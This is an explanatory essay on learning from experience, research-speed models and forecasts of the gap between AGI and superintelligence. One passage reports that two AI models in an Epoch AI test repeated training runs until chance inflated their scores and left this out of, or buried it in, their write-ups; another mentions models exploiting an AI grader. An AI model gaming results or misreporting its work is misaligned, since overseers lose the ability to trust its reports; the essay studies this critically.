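A forecasting bot that gets its results after a year can't learn from them until then, whereas Go programs and theorem provers get their results almost immediately. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI systems can learn from the results of their own actions in most other fields too.

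Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept much of the copying argument. They think imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important subjects, and that progress from human data alone is already slowing. They want AI systems to produce their own data, which would improve as the systems did. AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more with a proof checker. In the worked curve, learning from such data would make *r*, the speed of discovery, rise with the system's skill.

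### Four changes to how AI learns

Most language models deal with one short conversation at a time and carry little over to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning for months or years, so they can discover effects that appear late. For example, a new exercise routine might disrupt someone's sleep in the first week but improve it by the third month. A health assistant that learned only from the first week would advise against the routine.

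They also want agents to act in the world, for instance by running programs, operating a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. An agent could then collect facts that nobody has recorded. The model trained on pre-1800 medical books needed records of patients who hadn't been bled, which an agent could produce by running a trial.

Their third proposal is to give agents *grounded rewards*, which are based on measured outcomes. If experts score an agent's plans before anyone tries them, the agent can't learn a strategy that the experts underrate. People can still supply a grounded reward by reporting a result, for example by saying whether a cake was good after eating it instead of guessing from the recipe.

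Finally, agents would not have to reason in human language, and they would plan with a *world model*, a learned prediction of the effects of their actions. Suppose one idea in a hundred works and each takes a month to test. An agent that tested ideas at random would need about a hundred months per success. If its world model could narrow the choice to ideas of which one in five works, it would need about five months.

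The essay reports no experiment that combines all four changes. Its examples of superhuman learning are mostly games, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never moved beyond simulations with a clear score to open-ended problems. They expect this to change because agents can now use computers much as people do, and because many things in the world can be measured, such as profit, exam results and carbon dioxide levels.

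However, a measure related to a goal can differ from the goal. A language tutor rewarded for a student's exam results might teach exam tricks. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward based on user feedback, which would help when users notice the problem but would also bring back some of the limits of human judgement.

### What Silver and Sutton have done since

Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded a company called Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's August 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objected that a language model's weights never change while people are using it. One obstacle to updating them during use is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new example damages what a network already knew. The company behind the programming tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in one batch, but that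 doesn't let one user teach a personal copy something specific.

Sutton's remedy is to give each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding new units with random weights. He calls the problem "totally curable" and hopes to combine these methods within a couple of years. Nobody has done this yet, so agents that learn continuously for years are still mostly a plan.

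Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The company is trying to build a "superlearner" that starts with no knowledge and works out mathematics, science and language for itself. In an October interview summarised on the podcast page for Sequoia Capital's *A Model For Everyone* (2026), Silver predicted strong evidence within a year and superintelligence in three.

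There are no results yet to compare with that prediction. By 14 November 2026, Ineffable had published no papers, and its website had nothing more technical than an introductory note from January, according to FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026). FutureSearch's median forecast for a first paper, test result or demonstration is November 2027.

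### When can a system learn from its own results?

A system learns quickly from experience when it can measure the outcome, gets the result soon, and can fail many times without serious harm. Tasks outside games and proofs differ greatly on all three conditions.

| Task | What the system can measure | Time to a result | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Whether Lean accepts the proof | Seconds | Computing time |
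| Improving a chemical mixture | How much of the product it makes | Hours | Materials and equipment time |
| Running a café | Profit | Months | Lost money |
| Treating a disease | Patients' health | Years | Money, and possibly patients' health |

The answer also depends on whether lessons from one task help with another. An agent that gets only ten attempts at a task must learn most of the skills it needs from other tasks. DeepMind had to train AlphaZero separately for each game, which was practical because a computer can play games quickly. Testing treatments takes too much time and money for anyone to train a separate system from scratch on each disease. If practice in mathematics and programming makes a model better at designing medical trials, that practice can partly make up for a shortage of experience with trials.

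Drug trials show how slow learning from experience can be. Suppose a new drug's last large trial and approval take three and a half years in total. Ten rounds, each using what was learned from the last, would take 35 years. If checking a proof takes ten seconds, a theorem prover that learns from each result before its next attempt could finish ten rounds in under two minutes, not counting the time spent producing the proofs. A company could test many drugs at once and learn more from each round, but each round would still take three and a half years.

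A drug trial yields more information than a proof check, since doctors measure many things about each patient, some of them long before the trial ends. A better system would also need fewer rounds, as in the example of the world model. But however clever the system is, it can't make a slow disease progress faster. Silver and Sutton concede that the need for physical trials may act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

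### What laboratories have found

Chemistry experiments can be much faster than drug trials. *A Mobile Robotic Chemist* (2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for better mixtures for using light to make hydrogen from water. It mixed samples, measured how much hydrogen they produced, and used the results to choose the next batch. In eight days it ran 688 experiments, an average of one every 17 minutes, and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with.

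That experiment met the conditions for learning from experience because the researchers had chosen a goal that a machine could measure in hours. They had also limited the robot's search by choosing the possible ingredients.

Measurement is harder when a system is looking for something new. In 2023, researchers at an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making about 40 new materials in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. They partly blamed unreliable automated analysis of the X-ray data used to identify the materials. A system trained on those results would have learned from false successes, just as a language model does when its checker accepts wrong answers.

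AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed per success. The founders of the drug-design company Chai Discovery say its model Chai-2 raised the share of newly designed antibodies that work in a first laboratory test from under 0.1 percent to 16 percent, according to Sequoia Capital. At that rate, a laboratory would need to test about six designs per success instead of more than a thousand. The founders still want to run more experiments.

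They hope to shorten drug discovery from nine months to nine days. If the final trial and approval still took three and a half years, the combined time would fall from 51 months to about 42, a saving of 17 percent. The real percentage would be smaller because this leaves out the earlier trials. The final trial and approval would grow from 82 percent of the combined time to more than 99 percent, so almost any further saving would have to come from speeding them up.

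### Can simulations replace slow experiments?

A simulated car can crash a million times without hurting anyone. In the interview with Sutton and Javed, the investor Sonya Huang pointed out that several newer self-driving companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulations, find where they differed from real roads, and correct the differences. People's understanding therefore still limited what the cars could learn.

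Sutton's objection goes further. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any program that could represent it, an idea they call the *big world hypothesis*. A simulation of a robot leaves out some of the friction and wear in its motors, and no simulation can reveal what a particular investor is thinking. For the same reason, Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to rely on *synthetic data*, which is training data that a program generates.

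This objection is strongest where nobody knows the rules. If doctors in 1800 had written a simulation of the human body, bloodletting would have worked in it because they believed it worked. Where people do know the rules, a simulation can teach a system things its builders never knew. People invented the rules of Go, but AlphaGo Zero still found moves they had missed. Engineers know the equations for airflow, so they can simulate air flowing over a wing they have never built.

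An imperfect simulation can still save time if it rejects most of the bad ideas, because researchers then only need to run real experiments on the rest. But a system trained in a simulation for long enough may find and exploit the simulation's errors, so someone has to keep checking the results against reality.

Javed proposes that agents learn their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go, much like Silver and Sutton's world model. Sutton said that nobody in the field had yet built a system that learned such a model and planned with it. That claim is too strong for games, since DeepMind published a program in 2020 that did this in Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with concepts it has worked out itself, is harder to dismiss.

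### Can another AI judge the work?

For work such as legal advice, developers can train an AI model to grade the answers. This gives immediate feedback, but a grader trained on people's ratings will share their blind spots. Long training against such a grader also tends to produce answers that exploit its errors, as DeepSeek found when it used one to reward helpfulness.

Developers could instead train the judge model on outcomes, such as which legal arguments won in court. It could then learn to rate a strategy highly even if most lawyers dislike it. But it would need many past cases to learn from, and it would be least reliable on strategies unlike any that lawyers had tried.

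Some companies are already trying to train models on real work. DeepSeek's method compared 16 attempts at the same question, but a lawyer can't argue the same case 16 times. The startup Trajectory says it has a version that learns from a single real attempt, and an AI grader that lets a model learn as much from a hundredth of the data. Its co-founder also says the legal AI company Harvey trained an open model whose score on Harvey's own test rose from 4 to 18 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and a model that scores 18 percent probably still has plenty of human skill to copy. The result suggests that training on this kind of work is practical, but doesn't show how fast a model would improve once it matched the best lawyers.

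### Does a system have to copy people first?

A system that starts with no knowledge rarely succeeds at anything, and this exploration problem is much worse outside a computer. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, then at 86 experiments a day the Liverpool robot would take more than three years on average to succeed once.

Robotics companies mostly start by copying people. Josh Gao, whose company Mecka AI sells training data for robots, says the industry is settling on roughly a million hours of first-person recordings, tens of thousands of hours of robot data, and a few hours of a person controlling the robot as it does its actual task.

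Starting with human knowledge doesn't have to hold a system back. AlphaGo Master began with human games and still came close to AlphaGo Zero's strength. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, and expects developers to copy experienced agents so that new ones don't have to start from scratch. Ineffable is making the riskier bet that a system can do without human data entirely. If that fails, Silver and Sutton's broader proposal could still work with agents that begin by copying people.

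### AI research as a special case

AI research meets the conditions for learning from experience better than medicine does. Researchers can run experiments on computers, measure the results with tests, and often get an answer within days. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who leads reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was one of the first people to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. AI might therefore get better at improving AI even if drug trials stay as slow as they are now.

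In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson thinks AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms even if it excelled in the laboratory but not in the real world. He and James Tillman also discuss a complication, which is that some of the most important advances, including the transformer, pay off only in large models. An AI researcher limited to small, cheap experiments could therefore test a breakthrough and wrongly reject it. Testing such an idea properly could take a training run costing millions of dollars, and even a very fast AI researcher could afford only a few.

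## How long a gap between AGI and superintelligence does the argument predict?

The argument predicts a longer gap than earlier progress would suggest, but not a specific number of years. If AI reaches AGI mainly by copying people, it will soon have nobody left to copy, and the time to superintelligence will depend on how fast somebody discovers better methods. The worked curve put the next stage at ten years, but only as an illustration.

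The main reply is that AGI could make these discoveries itself. Skilled AI researchers make discoveries, so a system that matches them should be able to improve AI at least as fast as they do. Training a large model also takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained an AGI could run thousands of copies on the same computers. The Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a scenario with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking in a day as 900,000 experts.

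Whether this would make the gap short depends on how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by how much each one contributes to growth. In the industries, products and firms they studied, the number of researchers rose substantially while each one's contribution fell sharply.

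Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of components that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

AI researchers would also use up the easy ideas, which seems to favour a long gap. But chips improved much faster than the research effort grew. Chip density doubled every two years, or 20 times over 40 years, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is only a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced almost five doublings of chip density.

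Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that each improvement adds more to the research effort than the next improvement requires. Better AI software could add to that effort directly, because it lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers. With better chips, companies still had to hire more engineers.

### The returns parameter

Economists and forecasters measure this balance with the *returns parameter*, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative research input is all the research done on the problem so far. The parameter's usual symbol is *r*, which is unrelated to the speed of discovery in the worked curve.

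Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, and that twice as many copies do twice as much research. We can then work out how long each doubling of software performance takes:

1. To double performance, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so research goes twice as fast.
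3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. The table shows the total time as a multiple of the first doubling time.

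| *r* | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9.9 | 53 | 1,097 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take about 3.3 years when *r* is 1.5 and 9.9 years when it is 0.7. Twenty doublings, a roughly million-fold improvement, would take less than five years when *r* is 1.5 and over a thousand years when it is 0.7.

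The length of the gap also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If a huge number of fast copies could finish it in a month, the first five doublings would take only ten months with *r* at 0.7. The gap can therefore still be short when *r* is low, but only if superintelligence is a few doublings away, because progress slows after the initial burst.

### What is *r* for AI software?

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers in the field has grown, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. They concluded that software has probably improved faster, which puts *r* above 1. They therefore think the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power.

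This method could overestimate *r*. Human researchers had more computers to experiment on each year, so some of the improvement credited to them may have come from the computers.

The other reason comes from the copying argument. Some past software progress came from distillation, which can't take a developer beyond the best existing model, so *r* could be lower for discovery alone than for the historical mix of copying and discovery. Nobody knows how much lower, and *r* should also fall as software approaches whatever limits exist.

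### Experiments need computers too

Extra copies of an AI don't add computing power for testing ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses a simple formula for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It gives labour and computing power equal importance:

research speed ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With a fixed supply of chips, a hundred times as much labour makes research only ten times as fast.

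In the worked example, doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise the speed of research by a factor of only 1.41. With *r* at 1.5, each doubling of software performance would take 12 percent longer than the one before, instead of 21 percent less time. Five doublings would take 6.4 times as long as the first alone, compared with 3.3 times before. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

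That is probably too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the computing power many experiments need. If each doubling of performance halved the compute needed for every experiment, the same chips could run twice as many, and the original formula would apply again. But ideas that help only large models would still need test runs that use a lot of compute. Eth and Davidson list fixed computing power as one of the two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by software.

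### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

Some evidence about this balance comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team saw internal results for released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

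The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

Cotra worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Growth in computing power for training had not sped up, so better methods had to arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress. This takes four to nine times as much labour under the square-root formula. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because months of faster progress had already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about twelve.

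If that is right, AI made researchers about ten times as productive but only doubled the pace of progress. A hundred fast copies of an AGI would likewise shorten the gap by much less than a factor of a hundred.

The doubling also fits poorly with the simplest form of the copying argument, since progress sped up in the same year that AI passed the best mathematicians. But Lorica notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for systems to learn without copying anyone.

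### Can AI come up with the research ideas?

A company could speed up a great deal by having AI write code and run experiments while people supply the ideas. To improve itself at the pace in the worked example, an AGI would have to supply the ideas too.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The human-invented method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model using its own earlier mistakes. The models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen it. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

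GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent if we ignore that it made training much slower. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check everything such an AI researcher reported, which reduces the benefit of having thousands of copies.

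Newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training did better, though none matched its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. This is what we would expect if copying is easier than discovering, but having the idea wasn't enough, because the models still had trouble making it work.

Epoch AI's test used only one method, which is a small sample. The test was also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, and most new training methods that people try fail. A skilled human researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have found nothing. To compare AI with people fairly, we would need to know how often human researchers succeed at the same task.

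A July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues has a similar limitation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, calls the usual tests of AI research helpful but limited, because they cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. But those authors had already answered the same questions their own way, and NeurIPS also rejects most submissions.

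Improvements to existing code show a similar pattern. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that made a small program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said its strategy was similar to the best people's, "but executed better". By contrast, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a person doing original research found a new way of adjusting the model's weights that cut training time by 21 percent.

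The most optimistic figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three measures that would let the public follow progress inside AI companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude itself rated how much of each kind of task AI was doing. Claude found no kind that AI did fully autonomously.

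This is compatible with the poor results in the other two tests. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without having many original ideas, because much of AI research is engineering. The work left to people would still limit the speed of research. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, research could go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest.

All of these systems fall short of skilled researchers in at least some ways, so they aren't yet the AGI that the main reply describes. But they show why that reply depends on how AGI is defined. An AI that matched people at everything they had written down, but couldn't find good research ideas, would start the next stage at roughly the human pace of discovery.

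### How long do forecasters expect the gap to be?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the same stage would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July put the pace nearer 75 percent.

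Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts in response to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen on that schedule, they will be less than a year apart.

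Forethought expresses its forecast as an amount of progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60 percent that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone will produce more than three years of progress in less than one year. It gives a probability of about 20 percent that they will produce more than ten years of progress in that time. AI took roughly three years to go from GPT-4 to solving its first minor open problems largely on its own.

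| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario | AI can do all coding | Superintelligence | Under a year, or about a year and a half at 65 percent of the pace |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats the best human research teams | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Under a year, if both happen in 2027 |
| Forethought | AI does all AI research | More than three years of further progress | Under a year (60 percent chance) |
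| Cotra | AI in November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under a year, if the acceleration compounds |

These forecasts agree more closely than their evidence justifies, because several of them rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest source, and Cotra's extrapolation starts from the same report. Lifland and colleagues also use a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can drive further software progress without more computing power.

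One of their methods conflicts with the copying argument. It extrapolates *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments, in a straight line until AI passes the best human researchers by the end of 2027. In the typical run of their larger model, AI's research taste in September 2026 is about that of a median researcher. The straight line therefore passes through the upper half of the human range, where the copying argument predicts that progress will slow. Research taste is also hard to learn by trial and error, since it may take months to find out whether an experiment was worth running.

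The larger model represents how automation speeds up research instead of assuming a straight line, but its forecasting record is poor. Less than three months before the November forecast, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that the speedup is 1.7 times. The model predicted too little acceleration, but since it missed this badly, it could also be wrong about the next stage.

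Other forecasters disagree mainly about when the fast stage will begin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but expects such a system to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Arvind Narayanan's scepticism goes further, because it concerns how fast AI can affect the world outside the companies. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asked about AI systems inside these companies rising to the level of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said that would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Faster progress on well-defined tasks is weaker evidence, so METR's result needn't persuade someone who expects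 the difficulty to lie in less well-defined work.

Owen and Bye's test is evidence for a longer wait before the fast stage starts. They conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### The answer depends on what counts as AGI and superintelligence

None of the starting points in the table is quite AGI. A system could beat every human AI researcher while still failing at much freelance design work. In that case, AI could begin improving itself quickly before AGI arrived, and AGI and superintelligence might come within months of each other.

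A strict definition of AGI also shortens the gap. If AGI has to match people at every cognitive task, it arrives only when AI masters the most difficult one. By then AI may be far beyond the best people at most of the others. If we use a looser definition by which AI had already reached AGI in 2026, even the fastest of these forecasts leaves a gap of about a year.

The length of the gap depends just as much on how superintelligence is defined. AI that narrowly beats top experts at virtually all tasks would meet Lifland and colleagues' definition, but the term usually means AI that far exceeds those experts. Requiring that margin in medicine could add years, because physical trials are slow.

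Forethought's paper describes a much more distant end point, based on researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold improvement in software might bring. The 30,000 expert-level systems would become 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would also be about three times as far above the best human expert as that expert is above a typical one.

A million-fold improvement is about twenty doublings. If the first doubling took a month and *r* stayed at 1.5, all twenty would take less than five months. If *r* stayed at 0.7, they would take about 91 years, although the first five would still take less than ten months.
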